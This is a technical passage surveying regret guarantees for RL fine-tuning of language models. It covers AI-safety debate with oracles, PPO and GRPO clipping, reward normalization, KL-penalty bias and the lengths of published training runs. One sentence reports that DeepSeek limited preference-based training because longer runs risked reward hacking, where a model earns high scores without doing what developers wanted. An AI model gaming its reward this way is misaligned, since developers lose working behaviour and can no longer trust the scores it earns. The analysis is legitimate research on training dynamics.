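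An algorithm can have low local regret and very high ordinary regret. Suppose two actions always earn 1 and 0, and a softmax policy starts by giving the better one a probability of 0.001. The gradient's length is about 0.0014, below the tolerance of 0.01 in the example above, so the algorithm never takes a step. After 10,000 rounds, its local regret is about 0.02 and its ordinary regret is 9,990.

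For the same reason, low local regret does not lead to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which must rule out gains from large changes of strategy as well as small ones. Hazan and colleagues instead guarantee that in some round no player could gain much from a small change, judged against the other players' last $w$ strategies. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024) calls this concept non-standard because it does not define stability in terms of a distribution over joint play.

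Later work does obtain such a distribution. According to *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025), if every player in a smooth game uses projected gradient ascent with steps proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, their combined play approaches a local coarse correlated equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. "Local" means that the guarantee still covers only small deviations. The proof in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (2024) also depends on all players using the same step sizes and does not extend to adversarial players. A debate run that gives the estimator several updates for each prover update would not meet the step-size condition as stated.

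### Oracles for debate

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, by Xinyi Chen, Angelica Chen, Dean Foster and Elad Hazan, applies the oracle approach to games whose actions are texts. In a talk about this work, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan says a debate has perhaps $2^{1000}$ strategies. The square root of that number is about $3\times10^{150}$, so an ordinary best-response oracle is not enough.

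They therefore assume a smooth oracle, which adds a random number $z(y)$ to the total reward of each response before choosing the best:

$$\arg\max_y\Big\{\sum_{s<t}r_s(y)+z(y)\Big\}.$$

With exponential noise of a suitable size, one call per round gives expected external regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, which is enough for a zero-sum debate.

The oracle assumption is strong. If $z(y)$ follows a Gumbel distribution (a standard model of extreme values) with scale $1/\eta$, the oracle returns response $y$ with probability proportional to $\exp\big(\eta\sum_{s<t}r_s(y)\big)$. Each call therefore samples from the multiplicative weights policy, started from equal probabilities. The theorem counts each call as a single step, so it assumes a solution to the hardest part of training, computing that policy.

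Their main algorithm also controls internal regret, which is what a player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Low internal regret leads to a correlated equilibrium, which matters mostly in games that are not zero-sum. To succeed with probability $1-\delta$, the algorithm makes about $T\ln(T/\delta)$ oracle calls per round. For 1,000 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 9,900 calls per round and 9.9 million in total. Hazan describes the algorithm as not yet practical.

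The accompanying experiment tests a looser idea, that randomness improves debates. It dates from December 2023 and January 2024 and used gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, an early chat model, for both debaters and the judge. The questions were 100 random ones from the easy part of QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the passage, but the judge could not. After each of up to five rounds, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either continued or voted. The researchers compared four conditions:

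| Condition | How debaters generated text | Judge's probabilities as the debaters saw them |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Most likely token each time | Exact |
| Reward noise | Most likely token each time | Noise with standard deviation 0.2, separate for each debater |
| Debater sampling | Random sampling at temperature 0.8 | Exact |
| Combined | Random sampling at temperature 0.8 | Noise as above |

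All three kinds of randomness raised the share of correct verdicts above the control. The combined condition did best, and its improvement was significant in a one-tailed test ($p=0.045$). The judge also chose an answer more often ($p=0.035$). In the control condition, the judge's probabilities often stayed close to one half.

This is weak evidence about regret. The models' weights never changed, so nothing in the experiment was a no-regret learner, and nobody measured regret. A standard correction for testing three variants would lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which the main result does not meet. Randomness may also have helped simply because it makes repetition less likely. In a published transcript from the control condition, both debaters repeated almost the same text in each of the last three rounds.

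### What pretraining changes

The lower bounds may have little relevance to fine-tuning, because they describe the worst possible game, and the secret list has no pattern a learner could exploit. In language, similar arguments tend to earn similar rewards, and a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

For a fixed reward, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, make this reply precise. They study linear softmax policies with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ to the base model. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises any response's probability above the base model's. With rewards between 0 and $R$, every algorithm that accesses the model by sampling must draw a number of samples of order

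$$\min\big\{C,\;e^{R/\beta}\big\}.$$

The exponential appears because the penalty limits how far the optimal policy can raise any probability. The same paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to the lower bound on running time, with a running time polynomial in $C$ and the number of features. If the optimal policy nearly always gives a response that the base model gives once in 10,000 attempts, $C$ is about 10,000, which is manageable, unlike $10^{25}$.

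But good coverage does not make every training method efficient. SpannerSampling uses the base model to narrow its search throughout exploration. Foster and colleagues prove that methods that explore only with successive versions of the trained policy cannot match SpannerSampling in polynomial time.

Coverage can also help when the reward changes. Suppose a developer draws 11,600 responses to one prompt from the base model, then runs multiplicative weights only on that list. At most 1,000 responses can have a probability of 0.001 or more, and there is a 99% chance that the list contains all of them. Over 10,000 rounds, regret against any response on the list is at most about 216, even if the judge adapts to the learner. Each round requires scoring 11,600 responses, however many responses are possible.

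This method needs a separate list for every prompt, and its results don't carry over to new prompts. Sharing a network between prompts would bring back the approximation error. A single long text rarely has a probability as high as 0.001, although the list may contain other wordings that the judge rewards equally. A more serious limit is that the list will probably miss responses that are rare in every wording. If the base model produces a decisive objection once in a trillion attempts, the developer would need to draw trillions of responses to have a good chance of including it.

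## What do clipping and reward normalization change in PPO and GRPO?

Neither change gives PPO or GRPO a no-regret guarantee. Clipping limits how much one batch of samples can move the policy, but if the steps are small enough, it never takes effect and training is ordinary policy gradient. GRPO's reward normalization alters the objective, which can by itself cause linear regret when the reward changes between rounds.

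### The objectives, term by term

Generating responses is expensive, so PPO (2017) takes several gradient steps on each batch. The policy that generated the batch, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, stays fixed during those steps while the weights $\theta$ move. For a sampled token $a$ after prefix $s$, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)},$$

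averaged over the tokens in the batch. Here $\rho$ is the probability ratio, which starts at 1, and $A$ is an estimate of the token's advantage. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer end of the range, and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token, using a second network that predicts the final reward from each prefix.

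GRPO (2024) does without the second network. It samples a group of $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ to one prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and average reward $\bar r$, and maximizes

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{h=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,h}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,h},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta K_{i,h}\Big],\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

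All tokens in a response share the advantage $A_i$. Dividing by the length $|y_i|$ makes each token of a 100-token response count ten times as much as each token of a 1,000-token response. The last term, with weight $\beta$, estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy.

DAPO (2025) keeps most of this objective but sets the two thresholds separately, at 0.8 and 1.28. It also weights all tokens equally, regardless of response length, and drops the KL penalty.

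### When the gradient vanishes

Without clipping, each token contributes $\rho A\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ to the gradient. The minimum in the objective sets this contribution to zero in two cases:

| Advantage | Probability ratio | Term in the objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Up to $1+\epsilon$ | $\rho A$ | Pushes the token up |
| Positive | Above $1+\epsilon$ | $(1+\epsilon)A$, a constant | Zero |
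| Negative | $1-\epsilon$ or more | $\rho A$ | Pushes the token down |
| Negative | Below $1-\epsilon$ | $(1-\epsilon)A$, a constant | Zero |

Clipping removes a token's own gradient once its probability ratio has moved past the clipping limit in the direction set by the sign of its advantage. If the ratio has moved in the opposite direction, the gradient remains and pushes it back.

At the first step on a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* that a developer who takes only one step per batch therefore never uses clipping. PPO with exact advantages is then the plain policy gradient, so its regret grows linearly in matching pennies with a useless third action, whatever the clipping threshold. Regret is still linear with several steps per batch if the steps are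 so small that no ratio reaches 0.8 or 1.2.

### Why clipping does not confine the ratio

When clipping sets a sample's gradient to zero, that sample stops moving the probability, but other samples can still move it. Clipping therefore may not keep the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, although Mroueh (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that it does.

Suppose a question has one right answer with probability 0.01 and one wrong answer with probability 0.99. Clipping removes the gradient from samples of the right answer once its probability reaches 0.012. The wrong answer's ratio is then 0.998, so samples of the wrong answer still lower its probability. If training continues on the same batch, clipping removes their gradient only when that probability falls to 0.792. The right answer then has probability 0.208, a ratio of 20.8.

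Shared weights have a similar effect. Suppose yes is right for both questions in the earlier model, which answers yes with probabilities $\sigma(\theta)$ and $\sigma(2\theta)$. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where both probabilities are 0.5. The second question reaches a ratio of 1.2 first and stops contributing to the gradient, but the first question's gradient keeps raising $\theta$ until its ratio also reaches 1.2, at a probability of 0.6. The second question's probability is then 0.69, a ratio of 1.38.

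Also, the thresholds apply to each token separately, while the reward depends on the whole response. If each token of a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.01, clipping does nothing, yet the probability of the whole response has grown about 21,000-fold. GSPO instead clips the geometric mean of the token ratios, with much narrower thresholds. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.0004 for its GSPO baseline. At that value, samples of a 1,000-token response stop increasing the response's probability once it has grown by about 49%.

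Liu and Chen are most concerned about tokens with a negative advantage and a high ratio. The gradient from such a token is proportional to its ratio, which has no upper limit. They argue that this does more harm in GRPO than in PPO, because GRPO gives a negative advantage to every token of a wrong answer, including tokens in sound steps that also occur in right answers. Their method caps the ratio in all four cases, but they stress that this bounds the ratio used in the loss, not the policy's own ratio.

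### Comparison with multiplicative weights

Consider a response with probability 0.01 that gets a reward of 1 while all others get 0. Multiplicative weights with $\eta=1$ multiplies its probability by about 2.7 before renormalizing, which gives 0.027. Under PPO's usual clipping threshold, samples of this response stop raising its probability in a batch once it reaches 0.012. If nothing else raises it, the response needs at least 22 batches to reach a probability of one half, whereas multiplicative weights needs five updates.

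Multiplicative weights with $\eta\approx0.18$ would also apply a factor of 1.2 at an advantage of 1, and a small learning rate protects it when rewards change, so the slower pace is not in itself a fault. More importantly, the multiplicative weights factor, $e^{\eta A}$, depends on the advantage, while PPO's threshold is the same for every positive advantage.

Clipping also treats gains and losses unequally. Suppose a rare token is alternately good and bad, and training pushes its probability all the way to the clipping threshold each time. One rise and one fall multiply the probability by $1.2\times0.8=0.96$, so 50 such pairs reduce it to 13% of its starting value. Multiplicative weights would return it to that starting value. With DAPO's upper threshold, the product is 1.024, so the probability slowly rises instead.

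DAPO raised the upper threshold to 1.28. According to *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the aim was to let unlikely, exploratory tokens gain probability and to slow the policy's loss of randomness. An upper threshold of 1.2 restrains only tokens with probability below about 0.83, because a more likely token would need a probability above 1 to reach that ratio. With the threshold at 1.28, the response at 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 in one batch and needs at least 16 batches to reach one half.

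Wu and colleagues derive a similar asymmetry by limiting an estimate of the KL divergence, $\rho-1-\ln\rho$, instead of the ratio $\rho$ itself. A limit that allows ratios as low as 0.8 also allows ratios as high as about 1.23. They classify PPO, GRPO and DAPO as methods that do not enforce a true limit on KL divergence.

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases the clipping threshold on the exponential rule. In a group of eight with right-or-wrong rewards, and without division by the standard deviation, a right answer has an advantage of 0.875 if it is the only one and 0.125 if it is one of seven. With $\eta=1$, the target ratios in these two cases differ by a factor of $e^{0.75}\approx2.1$, but a fixed threshold clips both at the same ratio. GAPO lowers the upper threshold as the number of right answers grows, from 1.28 for one to about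 1.21 for seven. This is still far from multiplicative weights, since the exponential rule would allow a ratio of only about 1.04 for seven right answers if it allowed 1.28 for one.

### What the convergence theorems cover

*Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip*, by Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), gives convergence guarantees for the clipped objective with a KL penalty to a fixed reference policy. The guarantees hold when the reward is fixed, the gradients are exact, the policy has a separate logit for every action in every state, and the total step size per batch is small.

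Their strongest theorem uses the forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which reverses the usual order of the two policies. This penalty grows without limit as the learner's probability of any response that the reference policy gives approaches zero, so it keeps those probabilities away from zero. The gap between the learner's penalized reward and the best possible one then shrinks exponentially, so total regret is finite if the penalty counts as part of the reward.

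The rate can be extremely slow. For a single decision, it is proportional to the smallest probability in the reference policy times the square of the smallest probability during the run. If some response has a reference probability of 0.001 and the penalty weight is 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the gap falls by a factor of $e$ only after more than a trillion batches.

We also learn little about clipping from the theorem. In the proof, clipping is a source of error in the gradient, and the step-size condition keeps that error small. Combining the paper's inequalities shows that every probability ratio stays between 0.88 and 1.13 within a batch, so clipping never happens at the usual threshold of 0.2, which allows ratios from 0.8 to 1.2.

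For the KL divergence in its usual order, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, Liu and colleagues prove only that the gradient tends to zero, and that convergence is exponentially fast if the policy starts close enough to the optimum. They could not rule out probabilities tending to zero, which would make the gradient vanish even if the policy is poor.

Huang and colleagues' method, PPO-Lite, combines the clipped objective with a KL penalty whose reference is reset to the latest policy. The penalty determines the target, which is the multiplicative weights update. Clipping alone does not specify a target because, in the example with one right and one wrong answer, every policy with a success rate of at least 20.8% maximizes the clipped objective.

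In PPO-Lite, clipping limits the number of samples needed. Without it, a rewarded response with a ratio of 500 would count 500 times in the average and could dominate a batch. With clipping, the required batch size depends on the cap, not on how large the ratios become. Huang and colleagues prove that the total number of samples grows like $C R^3/\varepsilon^3$ times the logarithm of the number of policies the model can represent. Here $C$ is the initial coverage, rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and $\varepsilon$ is the target accuracy. The proof assumes that the model can represent every target and that each inner loop nearly maximizes the objective. They leave open how gradient steps would do this, because clipping makes the objective non-smooth.

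Their clipping thresholds are far wider than the commonly used ones. They choose the narrowest range that is certain to leave the target unclipped, from $e^{-2\eta R}$ to $e^{2\eta R}$, which is 0.14 to 7.4 when $\eta=1/R$. An upper threshold of 1.2 would correspond to an $\eta$ about 11 times smaller, and the theorem would then require about 11 times as many reference resets.

Clipping the advantages is another option. In *Towards Better Training Signal*, Huang, Liu and Chen (2026) start from policy mirror descent and shrink the vector of advantages in a state whenever its length exceeds a limit $\alpha$. For a fixed reward, they prove that the gap still falls like one over the number of rounds. The theorem does not cover their practical method, ACPO, which instead clips each token's $\rho A$ to between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ and drops the KL penalty.

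ACPO's effect also depends on the group size. GRPO gives the only correct answer in a group of $G$ an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.6 for a group of eight and 3.9 for a group of 16. The ACPO experiments used $\alpha=3$ with groups of eight. In a group of 16, that setting would remove the only correct answer from the gradient at the first step.

### Experiments with other forms of clipping

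Çağatan and colleagues remove the clip and subtract a quadratic penalty instead. Their method, CFPO, maximizes

$$\rho A-\frac{|A|}{2\epsilon}(\rho-1)^2.$$

The gradient now pulls a ratio back if it goes too far. Each token's term is largest at a ratio of $1+\epsilon$ if the advantage is positive and $1-\epsilon$ if it is negative, so the target ratio in this method also doesn't depend on the advantage's size.

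The following results compare alternative methods with standard clipping. For the mathematics benchmarks, the scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Change | Model | Measure | Standard method | Changed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the ratio in all four cases (Liu and Chen) | Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy, three competitions | 17.5 (GRPO) | 20.7 |
| Same | Same | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | 49.7 (GRPO) | 55.3 |
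| Clip $\rho A$ (Huang, Liu and Chen) | Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, four benchmarks | 67.3 (PPO) | 71.3 |
| Same | Same | Same | 70.6 (GRPO) | 71.4 |
| Threshold depends on advantage (Jia and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | 41.3 (GSPO) | 44.0 |
| Quadratic penalty (Çağatan and colleagues) | Llama3-8B | AlpacaEval score, adjusted for length | 7.25 (RLOO) | 11.26 |

RLOO is a clipped method that compares each response with the average of the others. The gains are modest, and most come from small models trained on mathematics. Huang, Liu and Chen report the best checkpoint from each run, which inflates all their scores. On mathematics, CFPO only matched GRPO.

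The second row matters most for regret because it concerns lost coverage. Before training, the model solved 53.3% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, and GRPO reduced that share to 49.7%. Capping the ratio prevented the loss. DAPO also reached 55.3% by raising the upper threshold instead.

GRPO's average accuracy rose from 10.4% to 17.5% in the same run, so the learning curve gave no sign of the loss.

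Jia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that clipping itself matters. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ratios grew with advantages until clipping became frequent, around step 600. With fixed thresholds, the correlation between ratios and advantages then fell, eventually approaching negative values, while with GAPO it stayed above 0.8. Late in training, the model trained with GAPO solved an average of 10.9 AIME 2024 problems in more than 5% of attempts, compared with 6.7 to 8.6 for models trained with fixed thresholds. Switching a fixed-threshold run to GAPO at step 600 also preserved the correlation, which suggests that earlier differences between the runs did not cause the later difference in correlation.

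None of these experiments measured regret or tested a changing reward. They do show that the form of clipping affects which responses the model still produces after training.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

For right-or-wrong rewards, Mroueh works out GRPO's advantages in terms of the success probability $p$. In a large group, a right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Ignoring clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, the average gradient for a prompt at the first step on a batch is

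$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\,\nabla p+\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\,\nabla p=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts instead of the average of $p$. A small change in success counts twice as much as in the original objective at $p=0.5$, and ten times as much at $p=0.01$ or $p=0.99$. Small groups weaken this effect because most groups at extreme success rates contain no signal. With 16 responses per group, the factor at $p=0.01$ is about 3.7 instead of ten.

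If every response has its own logit, both objectives have the same optimum, and the division changes only how fast each prompt improves. With shared weights, the division can also move the optimum. In the two-question model with its original right answers, yes and no, the highest expected reward is 0.575. GRPO's objective is highest at $\theta\approx-1.66$, where the model answers the first question correctly 16% of the time and the second 97%. The expected reward there is 0.562, so regret against the best policy the model can represent grows by about 0.013 per update, or 127 over 10,000 updates.

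Dividing by the standard deviation causes a more serious problem when rewards change between rounds, because it removes the size of each round's rewards. Suppose action A earns 1 and B earns 0 in every fourth round, while A earns 0 and B earns 0.2 in the other three. Always playing A earns 0.25 per round on average, compared with 0.15 for B. After the division, a lead of 0.2 counts as much as a lead of 1. Even with exact gradients, training pushes towards B three times as often as towards A and with similar strength, so the policy settles on B. Its regret then grows by 0.1 per round on average. Without the division, small policy gradient steps would lead to A.

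Clipped mirror descent fails on the same sequence if its limit $\alpha$ is 0.05, because it shrinks the advantages in every round to the same length. A judge that gives graded scores could produce such a sequence by awarding many small wins to one style of argument and a few large wins to another.

The division also weakens the KL penalty on hard prompts. Mroueh analyzes a process in which each round computes advantages from the previous policy and solves the penalized objective exactly, while the reference policy stays fixed. If the reference policy is right 1% of the time and the penalty weight is 1, the first round raises the success rate to 99.6%. Without the division, it would raise the rate only to 2.7%. Mroueh also proves that the success rate at any fixed point of this process exceeds the reference policy's.

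### The bias in GRPO's KL term

GRPO estimates the KL divergence from each sampled token as $u-\ln u-1$, where $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. Its average equals the KL divergence if the tokens are sampled from $\pi_\theta$. But GRPO samples them from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so each token's estimate should be multiplied by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO omits this weight and gives a corrected version.

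The omission matters even at the first step, when every weight is 1, because the weight also depends on $\theta$ and should contribute to the gradient. For one decision, the gradient that GRPO uses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y)\Big]=\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, the version for which Liu and colleagues prove global convergence. It leads to a different policy from the intended penalty. For example, with rewards of 1 and 0, a penalty weight of 1, no division by the standard deviation and a reference policy with a 1% success rate, training with fresh samples stops at a success rate of 10%, while the intended penalty would give 2.7%. The optimum no longer has the exponential form that links the penalized objective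 to multiplicative weights.

The forward penalty also pulls back more strongly when the learner's probability for a response falls close to zero. If the reference policy gives two responses 50% each and the learner gives them 99% and 1%, GRPO's penalty pulls back about 11 times as hard as the intended one. Zhang and colleagues report that their full method beats DAPO by up to six percentage points on AIME 2024 and 2025. Their method also changes the clipping and periodically updates the reference policy, so the gain can't be attributed to the correction alone.

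### Samples from an older policy

Reusing a batch introduces another error. To correct fully for the difference between the old and new policies, a token's ratio should be multiplied by the ratios of all the tokens before it, since those determine how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce the preceding text. PPO and GRPO use only the token's own ratio. If every ratio is 1.01, the full weight at the 500th token is about 145 instead of 1.01. The full weight would remove the bias, but a few samples could then dominate the gradient.

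Çağatan and colleagues tested how many times training can reuse each batch before becoming unstable, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. GRPO became unstable at about eight uses per batch and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations. More reuse raised rewards faster at first but increased the share of clipped tokens. CFPO remained stable over a wider range of reuse. Clipping therefore did not keep the policy close enough to $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for GRPO to use the same samples repeatedly.

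Part of the explanation is that reuse acts like a higher learning rate, which makes the learner overreact when the reward changes.

Delay alone is less harmful. Suppose multiplicative weights receives each reward function $k$ rounds late, so that in round $t$ it plays the policy it would otherwise have played in round $t-k$. One update changes the expected value of any reward between 0 and 1 by at most $\eta/4$, so the delay adds at most $k\eta T/4$ to regret. With the best $\eta$, the bound becomes

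$$\mathrm{Regret}_T\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{(1+2k)\,T\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)}{2}}.$$

A delay of four rounds triples the bound, but the bound still grows as $\sqrt T$, even against a judge that is also learning. This result requires exact updates and full feedback, so it does not apply to PPO or GRPO when they train on samples from an older policy.

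## How much does the guarantee promise after a realistic number of updates?

After about 1,000 updates, the guarantee keeps average regret below 0.1 only against policies within about 20 nats of the starting model. This assumes exact multiplicative weights and full feedback. The bound is useless after so few updates against a policy that always gives one arbitrary long text. Real runs have a weaker guarantee because they sample only a few responses per prompt and visit each prompt only once or twice.

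### Putting sizes into the bound

Exact multiplicative weights, run for $T$ rounds with the best learning rate for that $T$, has regret of at most $\sqrt{TD/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence from the comparator to the starting policy.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 1,000 tokens, the logarithm of the number of possible responses is $1000\ln(100{,}000)\approx11{,}500$. If the learner starts with equal probability on every response, this is also its distance $D$, in nats, from a comparator that always gives one particular response. After 1,000 rounds the bound is about 2,400. But regret over 1,000 rounds can't exceed 1,000, and the bound is informative only once $T$ exceeds $D/2$, or about 5,760 rounds.

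A pretrained model starts much closer to useful policies. For a comparator 20 nats away, the bound after 1,000 rounds is 100, or 0.1 per round. Another natural comparator, the base model restricted to the best 1% of its responses to each prompt, is $\ln100\approx4.6$ nats away, so the bound is 48, or about 0.05 per round.

To bring average regret down to $\varepsilon$, the learner needs $T=D/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds:

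| Comparator | Distance in nats | Rounds for 0.1 | Rounds for 0.05 | Rounds for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of the base model's responses | 4.6 | 230 | 920 | 23,000 |
| Any policy 20 nats away | 20 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| One fixed response, from a uniform start | 11,500 | 576,000 | 2.3 million | 58 million |

Twenty nats covers a comparator that always does something the base model does once in 485 million attempts. But a comparator that always produces one exact wording can be much further away. If the base model gives each token of a particular 1,000-token proof a probability of 0.9, a comparator that always writes that exact text is 105 nats away, and the bound after 1,000 rounds is 0.23 per round. A comparator that gives any correct proof, in the base model's mix of wordings, could be only a few nats away.

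These figures allow the reward to change every round. If the reward is fixed, total regret after the first round is at most $D/\eta$ however long the run lasts. With $\eta=1$, average regret against a comparator 20 nats away is then at most about 0.02 per round over 1,000 rounds. But running multiplicative weights separately at each token multiplies the required number of rounds by the response length, so for 1,000-token responses, the 1,000 rounds in the middle row become a million.

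### Good policies within a few nats

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It can return a response only if it is drawn, so it raises no response's probability by more than a factor of $n$. Its distance from the base model is therefore at most $\ln n$, or 5.5 nats for $n=256$. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, its expected reward is the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds, known as pass@$n$. Researchers often report this number, which makes best-of-$n$ sampling a convenient comparator.

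Some good policies are even closer to the base model. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin its responses with a period, a blank line and "Okay", which is only two tokens. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 42% to 78%, while a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. The base model already chose this opening with probability 0.14, so the policy that always uses it is about $\ln(1/0.14)\approx2$ nats away, assuming the probability is the same for every prompt. After 300 exact rounds, a learner's average reward would be within 0.06 of that policy's. In 300 actual steps of GRPO, the probability of the opening rose to 0.65.

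For Qwen3-14B, the best opening is about 3.2 nats away and raises accuracy from 72% to 87%, so a short run can improve a model substantially without having to match a distant comparator.

### How long published runs are

The largest run with full figures in these sources trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for reasoning without supervised fine-tuning first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the run took 10,400 updates, each on 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

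Most academic runs are much shorter. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama and Qwen models for two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, or about 190 to 310 updates. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), where the reward changes because the opponent is learning, runs stopped after 200 steps.

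The table gives the ideal bound on average regret for runs of these lengths:

| Run | Updates | Responses per update | Comparator at 4.6 nats | Comparator at 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | 512 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Chen and colleagues, arithmetic puzzles | about 310 | 320 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Self-play for safety | 200 | 128 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The bounds in the first row depend on what counts as a round. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 updates, so the run had 650 fresh batches. If each batch counts as a round, the two bounds rise to 0.06 and 0.12. DeepSeek also reset the reference policy every 400 updates. If each stretch between resets counts as one round of mirror descent, there were 26 rounds, and the bounds are 0.30 and 0.62.

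A developer can't always add more rounds. In its later training of R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, where the model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose coding scores dropped sharply when the developers simply extended it. In other cases, progress stopped and the KL divergence jumped. Resetting both the reference policy and the optimizer's state restored progress.

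### How far training moves the policy

Chen and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the initial and trained models. After GRPO, the divergence was 0.4 to 4.1 for instruction following and general knowledge, and 35 and 71 for the arithmetic puzzles. After supervised fine-tuning on the same puzzles, it was roughly 800 to 1,250. If these are nats per response, the exact bound after 310 rounds is 0.24 per round for a comparator 35 nats away and 0.34 for one 71 nats away.

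But they measured $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi)$, whereas the regret bound uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)$. If training eliminates a wrong answer that the base model often gave, the measured divergence becomes infinite, while the one in the bound may be less than 1 nat. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) suggests that the two are approximately equal while the policy stays near its starting point, but may differ in long runs. Using the measured divergence in the bound is therefore reasonable for the small values but doubtful for 35 and 71.

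Other sources report KL per token, which makes the distance look small. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most fine-tuned models stayed within 0.3 nats per token of their starting model. Over a 1,000-token response, that could add up to 300 nats, which would make the regret bound 0.39 per round after 1,000 rounds.

Some runs hardly change the model. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that KL rose from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run, but was still near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps in runs with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Those runs kept nearly all of the base model's regret, whatever the bound for their number of updates.

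Training may favour policies close to the base model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning tends to choose these from among the policies that solve a new task, even without a KL penalty. They attribute this to training on the model's own samples, and prove a version of the result in a simplified setting. With right-or-wrong rewards, the closest policy that always succeeds is the base model restricted to its right answers, and exact multiplicative weights converges to this policy.

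### What this calculation leaves out

All these bounds leave out sampling error and approximation error, and either can be larger than the bound itself.

The calculation also assumes that every round updates the policy on every prompt. Over its 10,400 updates, DeepSeek-R1-Zero saw each question 1.6 times on average and gave about 26 responses to it. If training on a question changed the policy only on that question, $T$ would be 1 or 2, and the bound would be useless for any comparator more than 4 nats away. Long runs depend on what the network learns from one question also helping with others.

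The run's total of about 5.3 million sampled responses sets another limit. A useful behaviour that the base model shows once in 485 million attempts is only 20 nats away, and the ideal bound against it is 0.03 per round. But the run would probably never have sampled that behaviour unless earlier training had made it more common.

### Known and unknown run lengths

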